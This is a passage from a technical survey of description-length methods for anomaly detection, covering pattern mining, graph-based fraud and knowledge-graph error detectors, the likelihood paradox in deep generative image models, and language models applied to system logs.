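Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, lists three things that the designer of such a method must choose: the kind of pattern, how to encode patterns and data, and the search algorithm. As in any two-part code, the encoding of the model is the most open to dispute, and Galbrun notes that it can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". In the login example, adding two bits for each item listed in the code table would make Krimp reject {guest, Wi-Fi, night}. The odd record would still have the longest code, but the gap between it and the other guest logins would shrink from 5.5 bits to 2.

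Results also depend on the choice of candidate patterns. Asadi and Varadharajan, whose malware data have 22,761 possible items, note that a high minimum support leaves only short, obvious patterns, while a low one can produce more candidates than a computer can handle. Smets and Vreeken had to set the minimum support at 400 records for one chess data set. OC3's AUROC there was only 0.686, compared with 0.823 for the nearest-neighbour method, and Smets and Vreeken suspect that characteristic patterns were missing.

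They recommend the lowest practical minimum support, but this can make outliers in the training data harder to detect. With a minimum support of one in the login example, Krimp accepts the odd record itself as a pattern. The total falls from 51.0 to 42.3 bits, and the odd record's code shrinks from 6.9 bits to 3.3. The new code table is better by the MDL criterion, even though the outlier stands out less.

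Finally, Krimp's search is not guaranteed to find the shortest description. There are finitely many code tables for a given set of items, so a program could in principle try them all, which is impossible for Kolmogorov complexity. In practice there are far too many. Vreeken and colleagues calculate that with six items, as in the login example, there are about 4.9 · 10^87 ways to choose and order a code table for covering a single record. They also show that adding an itemset can help or harm compression, and that the effect is hard to predict because the itemset takes items away from other patterns. A search therefore cannot safely rule out large groups of tables. Krimp's greedy search tries each candidate only once. A later method, Smets and Vreeken's *Slim*, finds shorter descriptions than Krimp does.

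A record can have a long code because it is unusual or because the search missed the pattern that would have covered it. To help tell these cases apart, an analyst can look for other records that share the uncovered items, or repeat the search with different candidate patterns and see whether the record keeps its rank.

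## Graphs: repeated substructures and rules

A graph consists of vertices, such as people or accounts, and edges that link them. Krimp's patterns are combinations of values within one record, so they cannot represent connections between records. Description-length methods for graphs use connected pieces of the graph, or rules about which links to expect. Renumbering the vertices leaves a connected piece unchanged, unlike the squares of an adjacency matrix in the block decomposition method.

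### Counting the bits of a graph

Cook and Holder, in *Substructure Discovery Using Minimum Description Length and Background Knowledge*, describe SUBDUE, a program that finds repeated pieces of a graph. It encodes a labelled graph in three parts. For v vertices and l possible labels, the first part states the number of vertices and the label of each:

log₂ v + v · log₂ l.

The second part describes the adjacency matrix one row at a time. It first states how many 1s a row contains, then which of the possible positions they occupy. If row i has kᵢ ones and no row has more than b, this part takes

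(v + 1) · log₂(b + 1) + Σ log₂ C(v, kᵢ)

bits, where C(v, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from v. This suits graphs with few edges. The positions of two links among 1,000 vertices take 19 bits, while a plain listing of the row takes 1,000. The third part gives each edge a label and a bit for whether it has a direction, which takes 1 + log₂ l bits per edge. It also needs some extra bits if two vertices can share several edges.

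SUBDUE looks for a connected substructure S that minimises

DL(S) + DL(G|S),

where DL(S) is the description length of the substructure and DL(G|S) is that of the graph after a single vertex has replaced each copy of S. Suppose a graph records six purchases:

```
five purchases:  order → invoice → payment,  order → payment
one purchase:    order → invoice → refund,   order → refund
```

There are four vertex labels, and the edges are all directed and unlabelled, so the third part of the code is unnecessary. The number of vertices, 18, takes 4 bits to encode, their labels take 36, and the edges take 99, for a total of 139 bits. If S is the regular purchase, describing it takes 17 bits. Replacing its five copies leaves a compressed graph of eight vertices, five labelled S and three from the odd purchase. This graph takes 44 bits, so the total falls to 61. If the sixth purchase were also regular,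 the compressed graph would take 17 bits, so the odd purchase adds 27.

The purchases in this example are separate from one another. If a supplier were linked to one of the invoices, the compressed graph would also have to record which vertex inside S the link reaches. A code that leaves out this information is lossy, and its lengths are too short.

To find S, SUBDUE starts with single vertices and extends the most promising candidates by one edge at a time, in every possible way. It stops when it runs out of candidates or reaches a limit on computing time. It can also count near-copies as instances of S. After replacing the copies, it can search the smaller graph again and find patterns made of earlier patterns.

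### Rare parts and near-copies

Noble and Cook applied SUBDUE to anomaly detection in *Graph-based anomaly detection* (2003), which introduces two techniques. The first looks for unusual substructures anywhere in a graph. Rarity alone is a poor way to find them, since almost any sufficiently large piece of a graph occurs only once. The second compares whole subgraphs and ranks them by how little SUBDUE compresses them over repeated passes. In the purchase example, it would pick out the sixth purchase because that purchase contains no copy of S.

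Eberle and Holder, in *Anomaly detection in data represented as graphs*, look for small deviations. They reason that people committing fraud try to make their activity look normal, so an illegal action should differ from a common pattern in only a few details. Their system, GBAD, uses SUBDUE to find the best substructure and then applies three detectors:

| Detector | Change it looks for | Example among the purchases |
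|---|---|---|
| GBAD-MDL | a modified part | a refund in place of a payment |
| GBAD-P | an unlikely addition | a second payment linked to the same order |
| GBAD-MPS | a missing part | a payment without an invoice |

GBAD-P estimates how often each addition to the normal pattern occurs. If 980 of 1,000 purchases also have a delivery and two have a second payment, the second payment has a probability of 0.002 and stands out. A record that shares nothing with the normal pattern would have the longest code and so rank first by code length, but GBAD ignores it because it is not a near-copy of the pattern. Looking only for near-copies helps find disguised fraud, but detecting anomalies that nobody tried to disguise requires another method.

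Muniyappa and Velampalli (2025), in *Context-Based Fake News Detection using Graph Based Approach*, applied GBAD to news about COVID-19. They turned each article into a small graph with branches for people, organisations, places, verbs and nouns. Their data contained 3,602 news items, including fake articles that they had made from real ones. They give one find for each detector:

- GBAD-MDL learned the pattern that a vaccine was rejected, and flagged a report that it was approved.
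- GBAD-P learned that the president was infected, and flagged a report that he was not.
- GBAD-MPS learned that lawmakers criticised the Sinovac vaccine, and flagged a report that the government did.

These examples show that GBAD can find reports that contradict the majority. Muniyappa and Velampalli do not give detection or false-alarm rates or compare GBAD with another method. A contradiction is also weak evidence that a report is false. If regulators reject a vaccine and later approve it, the first true report of the approval will look just like the fake one.

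### Rules with exceptions

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, such as "War and Peace, written by, Leo Tolstoy". Programs build many of these graphs from web pages, so they contain errors and gaps. A repeated substructure can help to find an error, but a gap is easier to describe as a broken rule. For example, if books have authors but the graph lists none for *Frankenstein*, a fact is probably missing.

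*What is Normal, What is Strange, and What is Missing* (Belth, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced KGist, which summarises a knowledge graph as a set of such rules. A rule applies to every entity of a given type and specifies which links the entity should have. It can follow several links in a row, as in "books have authors, who were born in countries". The description of the graph contains the rules, the exceptions to each rule, the entities that each rule connects where it holds, and a list of the links that no rule explains.

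Exceptions limit how general a rule can be. If a rule applies to n entities and e of them break it, identifying the exceptions takes log₂ C(n, e) bits, plus the bits for their number. KGist divides these bits equally among the exceptions, so an entity's anomaly score is

Σ (1/e) · log₂ C(n, e),

where the sum runs over the rules that the entity breaks. A rule that applies to 1,000 books with 10 exceptions gives each exception 7.8 bits. With 400 exceptions, each gets only 2.4 bits, because breaking a loose rule is weaker evidence of an anomaly.

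Links that no rule explains also get an equal share of the bits needed to list them. On NELL, a knowledge graph with 46,682 entities and 231,634 links, KGist's basic rules explain 79% of the links. Each remaining link takes about 26.5 bits because it must be identified among all possible combinations of two entities and one of 821 relations. To rank these links, KGist adds the anomaly scores of the two entities each link connects.

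The program builds simple candidate rules from the links in the graph and ranks them by how much they could shorten the list of unexplained links. It accepts each rule that reduces the total description length, then combines related rules. For NELL, the final 573 rules reduced the description to 64% of its original length. Choosing the same number of rules by frequency alone nearly doubled the length, because many of those rules explained the same links. AMIE+, an established program for mining logical rules, produced 32,676 rules for the same graph.

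Belth and colleagues tested error detection by planting four kinds of error in NELL, choosing 0.5% of the entities for each kind. The detectors had to separate the affected links from an equal number of correct ones. The table gives the AUROC for KGist, AMIE+ and TransE, which represents entities and relations as vectors.

| Planted error | KGist | AMIE+ | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing type label | 0.608 | 0.441 | 0.602 |
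| Extra type label | 0.512 | 0.495 | 0.566 |
| Wrong link | 0.842 | 0.890 | 0.413 |
| Swapped type label | 0.663 | 0.489 | 0.553 |
| All errors together | 0.605 | 0.487 | 0.578 |

KGist has the best overall score, 0.605, but this is only a little better than guessing. The top of its ranking is more useful, since 74% of the first 100 links were affected by an error. In the test for wrong links, KGist's AUROC is high, but only about 1% of its first 100 links were wrong, compared with 19% for AMIE+. A likely reason is that KGist adds the scores of a link's entities to the link's own score, so correct links between very irregular entities can rank above wrong links between ordinary ones.

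KGist did better at finding gaps. Belth and colleagues removed 5% of the entities and checked whether the remaining entities broke a rule that required the missing ones. KGist located 76% of the missing entities in NELL and 93% in DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia. A version of AMIE+ trained on examples of gaps located 66% and 82%. Link prediction, the usual way to complete a knowledge graph, cannot find missing entities because it only suggests links between entities already in the graph.

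Belth and colleagues report only recall here because an apparent false alarm may be a real gap in the original graph. For example, KGist found that NELL listed no sports teams for Pennsylvania, although the Steelers and the Eagles are based there. But a method can raise its recall by reporting more gaps, so these figures do not show how many of the reported gaps are worth checking.

### Order in time

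Some facts are wrong only because of their date. "Obama, president of, United States" is correct for 2010 but not for 2023. KGist's rules have no dates. Zhang, Ying and Shao (2024) add dates in AnoT, a detector described in *Online Detection of Anomalies in Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Interpretability*. Its basic rules describe kinds of fact, such as "a person wins a prize". Arrows between the rules show which facts usually come first, such as a nomination before a prize or an election victory before a presidency. An arrow can also start from two facts, as when one country's visits to two others precede an agreement between those two.

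AnoT uses MDL to choose which rules and arrows to keep, but its anomaly scores are not code lengths. For a new fact, AnoT finds the matching rules, counts the known facts that each one covers, and takes the reciprocal of the sum. A fact whose rules cover 500 known facts scores 0.002, and one whose only rule covers four scores 0.25. For a second score, which measures support from earlier facts, AnoT follows the arrows backwards and checks whether the expected earlier events took place and whether the time since then is usual. If an expected earlier event is absent but would fit the rules, AnoT reports it as a missing fact.

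AnoT also uses description length to determine when to rebuild its rules. It adds rules as new facts arrive and counts the bits needed to encode the facts that its rules still cannot explain. When this count exceeds the same count for the original data, AnoT builds a new set of rules.

The tests used four collections of dated facts, three with 90,000 to 500,000 facts and one with 3.4 million. For each kind of error, Zhang and colleagues altered or deleted 15% of the valid facts. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the four collections. RE-GCN and TADDY are neural networks for graphs that change over time, and DynAnom is a statistical method.

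| Error | AnoT | RE-GCN | TADDY | DynAnom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity or relation | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Wrong time | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Missing fact | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

AnoT's advantage over RE-GCN is very small for wrong entities and relations but large for wrong times, where rules about order should help most. TADDY and DynAnom were at a disadvantage because they cannot use the types of entities and relations. The time errors were also fairly easy to detect, since Zhang and colleagues moved each date a long way to make sure the altered fact was wrong. An update a few days late would be harder.

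### Accounting ledgers

Double-entry bookkeeping produces graphs naturally. *Pattern Recognition and Anomaly Detection in Bookkeeping Data* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats each journal entry, which may contain several related transactions, as a small graph. Its vertices are accounts, and an edge runs from the account that a transaction credits to the one it debits. A company can have more than 100,000 journal entries in a year. The paper applies CompreX to details such as the date and the person who approved the entry, and a graph method called CODEtect to the flows between accounts.

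CODEtect, described in Nguyen, Liang and Akoglu's *Detecting Anomalous Graphs in Labeled Multi-Graph Databases* (2020), builds a table of patterns like Krimp's and gives shorter codes to the patterns it uses more often. The patterns are small graphs called motifs, with labels for account types such as cash, revenue or long-term assets. CODEtect starts with all the single edges that occur in the data, then repeatedly adds the larger motif that shortens the total description most, until no addition shortens it further.

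To encode an entry, CODEtect covers its edges with motifs that do not share an edge. For each motif, it records

- the motif's code;
- which accounts in the entry take which places in the motif;
- how many times the motif repeats on the same accounts.

The code is lossless because it records the accounts' places. An entry's anomaly score is its total code length. For example, an entry with three accounts and two edges might match a common motif with a 2-bit code. Assigning the accounts takes log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits and the number of repeats takes 1.5, so the total is 2 + 2.6 + 1.5 = 6.1 bits. If a wrong account type prevents the match, two single edges with 5-bit codes have to cover the entry. Each edge takes 5 + 2.6 + 1.5 = 9.1 bits, so the entry takes 18.2 bits.

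Nguyen and colleagues tested CODEtect on a year of entries from three companies, which they call SH (38,122 entries), HW (90,274) and KD (152,105). Accounting experts planted anomalies in 3% of the entries. For some tests they replaced a direct payment with a path through other accounts, as in money laundering, and for others they changed the type of an account. In the table, the first number is the AUROC and the second is the average precision, which would be about 0.03 for random guessing.

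| Company and anomaly | CODEtect | Single edges only | GLocalKD | GBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SH, indirect path | 0.958 / 0.548 | 0.932 / 0.413 | 0.916 / 0.405 | 0.906 / 0.373 |
| HW, indirect path | 0.995 / 0.772 | 0.906 / 0.733 | 0.843 / 0.563 | 0.930 / 0.555 |
| HW, account type | 0.918 / 0.359 | 0.883 / 0.192 | 0.902 / 0.301 | 0.920 / 0.555 |
| KD, account type | 0.716 / 0.403 | 0.715 / 0.082 | 0.702 / 0.096 | did not finish |

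GBAD scored best on changed account types at HW, but it did not finish on KD's larger data within five days. CODEtect's running time grows in proportion to the number of edges.

The column for single edges shows how much the motifs contribute. On KD, the motifs barely changed the AUROC but raised the share of true anomalies among the first 100 entries from 19% to 94%, which would greatly help an auditor who can examine only 100. Single edges already did well on the indirect paths, partly because the experts made sure each planted path had at least one rare edge. A launderer who used only common types of transfer would be harder to find.

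Raw code length also tends to rise with the size of an entry. But size does not explain CODEtect's results, because counting edges alone gave an AUROC of only 0.64 on the SH paths and 0.50 on the KD account types.

The original ledgers had no known frauds, so the researchers and their accounting partners examined the 20 highest-ranked entries. One recorded an unrealised foreign-exchange gain as cash, although by definition such a gain involves no cash. Another recorded giving up a machine to reduce a debt to a supplier. Each of these entries contained a motif that occurred nowhere else in the data. The findings justify a closer look by an auditor but are not evidence of fraud.

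GLocalKD is a graph neural network, so this experiment also compares CODEtect with neural detection. Nguyen and colleagues used GLocalKD's recommended settings and checked that other settings did no better. CODEtect had higher AUROC and average precision in all four tests. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GLocalKD does not use the direction of edges or the number of transactions between two accounts. The neural detectors in the ledger and dated-fact tests are also from the early 2020s. Muniyappa and Velampalli mention newer ones, including AnomalyGFM and UniGAD, but did not test GBAD against them. The results support the view that description length is competitive on labelled graphs of these kinds, but they do not show how it compares with the best current networks.

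### A fraud ring can have a short description

Suppose 30 people run a fraud together and all deal with one another, forming a clique, a group in which every pair is linked. In a graph of 1,000 people where each pair is linked with probability 1/2, each pair takes one bit to encode, whether or not it is linked. The whole graph therefore takes 499,500 bits with or without the clique, so its code length doesn't reveal the fraud.

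A shorter description of the graph with the ring names the 30 members and omits the 435 pairs among them, since all of these are linked. There are C(1,000, 30) possible groups of 30, so naming one takes 191 bits. The description therefore saves 435 − 191 = 244 bits, or at least 234 after allowing 10 bits to state the size of the ring. The graph's randomness deficiency is at least 234 bits, up to a constant, and the probability that a random graph reaches this level is at most about 2^(−234). Small cliques are not evidence of an anomaly. A random graph of this size usually contains a clique of 15, and naming its members takes more bits than the 105 saved by omitting their pairs.

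The strength of the evidence depends on the reference model, which states how common links normally are.

| Probability of a link | Bits for the ring's 435 links | Bits to name the members | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,890 | 191 | 2,699 |
| 0.5 | 435 | 191 | 244 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 191 | none |

In the last case, groups of 30 with every link present are common, so finding one is not evidence of an anomaly. The reference model may also include known groups. If the 30 people work in the same office, and the model links colleagues with probability 0.99, their 435 links take only 6 bits in total, and the ring looks like an ordinary office. A model without offices would flag every close-knit team.

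The first row of the table also shows how better compression can hide the ring. In a graph where only 1% of pairs are linked, each link takes 6.6 bits, so the ring takes 2,890 bits and a detector that flags long codes would flag it. But an MDL method that allows cliques as patterns will add this one to its model, because that saves almost 2,700 bits. The ring's links then take about 201 bits in total, including the bits that encode the ring's size. That is less than half a bit per link, the least of any links in the graph.

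Several of the detectors above can miss a fraud ring. KGist gives the links in a ring a score of zero if one of its rules explains them and the ring's members break no other rules. CODEtect gives short codes to a fraudulent motif that recurs often. GBAD looks for small departures from the most common pattern, so it can miss a ring that doesn't resemble that pattern.

A detector can avoid this by keeping the reference model fixed and reporting the patterns that save the most bits relative to it, as in the comparison of two codes for atypical sequences. The analyst then examines these patterns as well as the items that fit none of them. Many of the patterns will be families, offices or other harmless groups, unless the reference model already includes them.

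The detector also has to find the ring. There are about 2^191 groups of 30 to check, and counting each person's links helps little. When half of all pairs are linked, a ring member has on average only 14.5 more links than other people, which is less than one standard deviation.

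## Image models that give outliers high likelihood

A generative image model assigns a probability to every possible image, so it also defines a code length for each one. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that such a model can give short codes to images unlike its training data, contrary to what researchers had long expected. They trained Glow, the invertible network mentioned earlier, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographed house numbers). They also trained it on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits).

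| Training set | Test set | Bits per colour or grey value | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 | 1,437 |

On average, an image of a house number took 3,300 fewer bits to encode than a photograph of the kind Glow was trained on. A detector that flags long codes would therefore flag the normal photographs first. Images of a single colour took even fewer bits, at 0.589 per value. The reversal also appeared in PixelCNN models and variational autoencoders, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give photographs shorter codes than house numbers.

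The same effect also occurs in some other kinds of data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that smoothed brain recordings get higher likelihoods than genuine ones, and that completely flat channels also score high. The effect is uncommon in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why.

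### Why simple images get short codes

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a standard identity. If the images come from a source Q and the code from a model P, the average code length is

H(Q) + D(Q||P).

H(Q) is the entropy of the source, the lowest average length any code can achieve. D(Q||P), the relative entropy, is the number of extra bits the code for P needs. Only D(Q||P) measures how badly the images fit the model. Simple images have low entropy, so their total can be small even when the fit is poor.

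Nobody knows the entropies of these image sets, but suppose they are 10,000 bits for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for SVHN. Glow's code is then 641 bits longer than the entropy for a photograph and 2,339 bits longer for a house number, although the house number has the shorter code. A model trained on photographs never generates house numbers because there are far fewer typical house-number images than typical photographs, even though each one is more probable. With these entropies, there would be about 2^5,000 typical house-number images with a probability of about 2^(−7,339) each, so their total probability would be only 2^(−2,339).

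Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested how an image's complexity affects its likelihood. They simplified images of random noise in steps by averaging over larger and larger blocks of pixels. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Across 12 data sets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was −0.9 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. For separating SVHN from CIFAR-10, file size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's code length.

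Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. The two sets have similar average colours, but the pixel values in SVHN vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, where the density is high. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The variance of the pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, yet the house numbers now had lower likelihoods than the photographs. Variance therefore cannot explain the reversal, but entropy can. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels, which adds almost nothing to the variance but has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per value. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but its other figures fit only if this is the standard deviation.)

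### Subtracting the length of a compressed file

A simple remedy is to flag codes that are unusually short as well as those that are unusually long. This follows from the argument by Nalisnick and colleagues, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that normal images lie in the model's typical set, which is not necessarily where its density is highest. Such a two-sided test still misses outliers whose codes are of ordinary length. When Serrà and colleagues tried one on single images, it reached an AUROC of 0.845 on SVHN but only 0.458 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits.

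Their own method subtracts the length that an ordinary lossless image compressor needs:

S(x) = −log₂ P(x)/n − L(x),

where n is the number of colour values and L(x) is the compressed size in bits per value. A high S indicates an outlier. Like the bits saved in the test for atypical sequences, the score is a computable stand-in for randomness deficiency, here with an image compressor as the general code. A program can print x from its compressed file and a decompressor, so K(x|P) is at most n · L(x) plus a constant c. Hence

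δ(x) ≥ n · S(x) − c.

A single-colour image shows why the subtraction helps. Glow needs about 1,800 bits to encode it, but the colour can be specified in 24 bits. If the compressor handles uniform areas well, subtracting its compressed length from Glow's leaves a large positive score.

The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, using the compressor FLIF.

| Tested images | Glow, code length | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, code length | PixelCNN++, S |
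|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the reversal for simple images but helps much less with photographs of other objects. With PixelCNN++, it lowers the score on TinyImageNet, and its score on CIFAR-100 is close to chance. These two sets share some kinds of objects with CIFAR-10, so some of their images are not really outliers. The last row also shows that the test overstates how well Glow detects outliers. Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the normal examples, and even unseen CIFAR-10 images looked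 somewhat anomalous by comparison.

The choice of compressor can decide the result. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The identity for code lengths explains why. If R is the distribution that corresponds to the compressor, the average of n · S over images from Q is

D(Q||P) − D(Q||R).

The entropy cancels, but the score now depends on how badly the compressor fits the outliers. JPEG2000 probably encodes the sharp strokes of digits inefficiently, which lowers the digits' score.

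If the compressor's output is a prefix code, the false-alarm bound applies to n · S, so a positive S can count as evidence against the model. But an outlier can rank high without a positive score. If a compressor needed 14,000 bits for a photograph and 8,000 for a house number, the two would score about −3,400 and −700 bits. The house number would correctly rank as more anomalous, but its negative score would provide no evidence against the model under that bound.

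### A background model instead of a compressor

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) replace the compressor with a second neural network. They train it on the same data after changing usually 10 to 20% of the values at random. The changes destroy the shapes of objects but preserve general statistics, such as the amount of black background. The score is the difference between the two models' code lengths, so the background's contribution largely cancels.

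| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

In the DNA test, the likelihood depended strongly on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, and the ratio removed most of this effect. Unlike Serrà's method, this one needs settings for the background model, which Ren and colleagues chose using other outliers. The choice greatly affects the results. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that, in tests on SVHN, changing the training images at random gave an AUROC of 0.050. Another way of changing them gave 0.947, but this fell to 0.312 when the house numbers were made 1.8 times as bright.

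### The ranking depends on the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that even a perfect model would not make density a reliable score. A density is a probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when an invertible function f stretches the space:

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|.

In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume, replaces the derivative f′.

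Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 10 cm, and the probability density of an edge length s is s/50. We can describe each cube by its edge length, the area of one face or its volume, since each determines the other two.

| Recorded quantity | Density for a 1 cm cube | Density for a 9 cm cube |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Area of a face | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Volume | 0.0067 | 0.00074 |

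The small cube looks more anomalous by edge length, the large one looks more anomalous by volume, and the two are equal by area. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score above some positive minimum, there is a representation in which the density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Mapping the data to a standard normal distribution therefore does not solve the problem.

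The argument does not apply directly to discrete data. An invertible function only renames discrete items, so their probabilities and code lengths stay the same. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments assigned probabilities to discrete brightness levels, yet it also showed the reversal. A change of density therefore cannot have caused its reversal, but the entropy explanation covers both discrete and continuous data.

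But someone still has to choose the categories. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image whose pixels come in 1,000 nearly black shades, with an occasional white pixel. If white is as common as each shade of black, every pixel takes about 10 bits to encode and white does not stand out. If we merge the dark shades into one category, a dark pixel takes almost no bits and a white one still takes about 10. Le Lan and Dinh point out that splitting text into tokens involves similar choices.

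S also depends on the compressor. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same fixed way, each image keeps its probability, and its Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant. But a PNG file of the shuffled image may be much larger, because neighbouring pixels no longer resemble each other. S could therefore fall sharply even though the randomness deficiency would hardly change.

Researchers have replied to the objection in several ways:

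- Le Lan and Dinh themselves recommend ratios of two densities. The Jacobian appears in both and cancels, but the user has to state what the background distribution is.
- *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The Jacobian does not depend on these parameters, so it disappears from the gradient.
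- *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) accepts the dependence and proves that density gives the best possible AUROC if outliers are spread uniformly over the chosen space. The task is then to find a space where this is roughly true.

These replies leave the main point standing: a density score contains an assumption about where outliers lie. Ratios make that assumption explicit.

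### Recent explanations and current detectors

The entropy identity shows that the reversal is possible, but not why the models waste so few bits on images from outside the training distribution. If no photograph in that distribution could also be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. Poor fit alone does not explain the reversal, however. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found that a model trained on FashionMNIST also gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than its own generated samples, which it fits perfectly by definition.

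Their explanation is the continuous counterpart of the calculation with 2^5,000 house numbers. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways, so they lie close to a low-dimensional surface. The region around that surface has so little volume that a model can give it very high density but almost no probability. In their three-dimensional example, with suitable widths, the density around the outliers can be 1,000 times that around normal points, even though only one sample in a million comes from near the outliers. They cite earlier work showing that flow models such as Glow mainly capture relations between neighbouring pixels. Different kinds of image share these relations, which would explain why the high density falls on real house numbers.

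Lu and colleagues show that the tendency to give simple images high likelihood depends little on the training data. They trained Glow on a single CIFAR-10 image, the one to which the original model had given the lowest density. The new model's ranking of the test images had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original's. For iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel, the correlation was at least 0.94, but for PixelCNN++ it was only 0.13. An untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48 and an untrained iGPT almost none, so the tendency comes partly from the network's design and partly from training. Lu and colleagues consider the underlying cause an open problem.

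The best current explanation is therefore that outliers get high likelihood both because they have low entropy and because the models learn local regularities common to most images. The link between entropy and likelihood is a mathematical identity, while the evidence for the second cause comes from experiments with particular networks.

Kamkari and colleagues turned their explanation into a detector. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but it can vary in unusually few directions under the model. They compared it with the two corrections on the same flow models, and with a normalised autoencoder, a network designed for outlier detection at some loss of quality in the images it generates. The table gives the AUROC, with the training set before the arrow and the outliers after it.

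| Method | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | SVHN → CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Serrà's correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 | 0.965 |

Both corrections make detection worse when the training images are simple and the outliers complex, a case that plain likelihood handles almost perfectly. Researchers had often left such easy cases out of their comparisons. The new detector avoids this loss, but partly because of how the AUROC was calculated. Kamkari and colleagues used the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and one possible pair ignores dimension, so the AUROC cannot fall below that of likelihood alone. A user without known outliers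 would have to choose both thresholds in advance.

Better image generators have not solved the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found no strong link between a flow model's quality and its ability to detect outliers, and reports that diffusion transformers can fail catastrophically. Some newer methods use something other than the likelihood of the original image. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether the model's internal representation of an image has the expected distribution. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) adds more noise to an image the less it resembles stored normal examples, so that outliers get longer codes than normal images. This works even when the model receives only the noise, so the detection must come from the comparison with stored examples.

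## Language models on system logs

Language models compute code lengths in a similar way to image models, which can give simple outliers short codes. Researchers use language models to search system logs for intrusions and faults. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on the token that comes next is −log₂ of that token's probability. As with any next-symbol predictor, the losses on a line add up to the line's ideal code length. *Recurrent Neural Network Attention Mechanisms for Interpretable System Log Anomaly Detection* (2018) used this sum as the anomaly score of each log line.

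### Predictors and order-preserving compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used language models as general-purpose compressors. They also described how any compressor can serve as a predictor. If a symbol adds b bits to the compressed file, it gets a weight of 2^(−b), and the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Such predictors are poor in practice. Mazor and colleagues explain that one reason is that file lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the weights before scaling are powers of two. If 0 has a probability of 0.6 and 1 has a probability of 0.4, the closest probabilities the predictor can give are 2/3 and 1/3. This wastes 0.014 bits per symbol, or 140 bits over 10,000 symbols.

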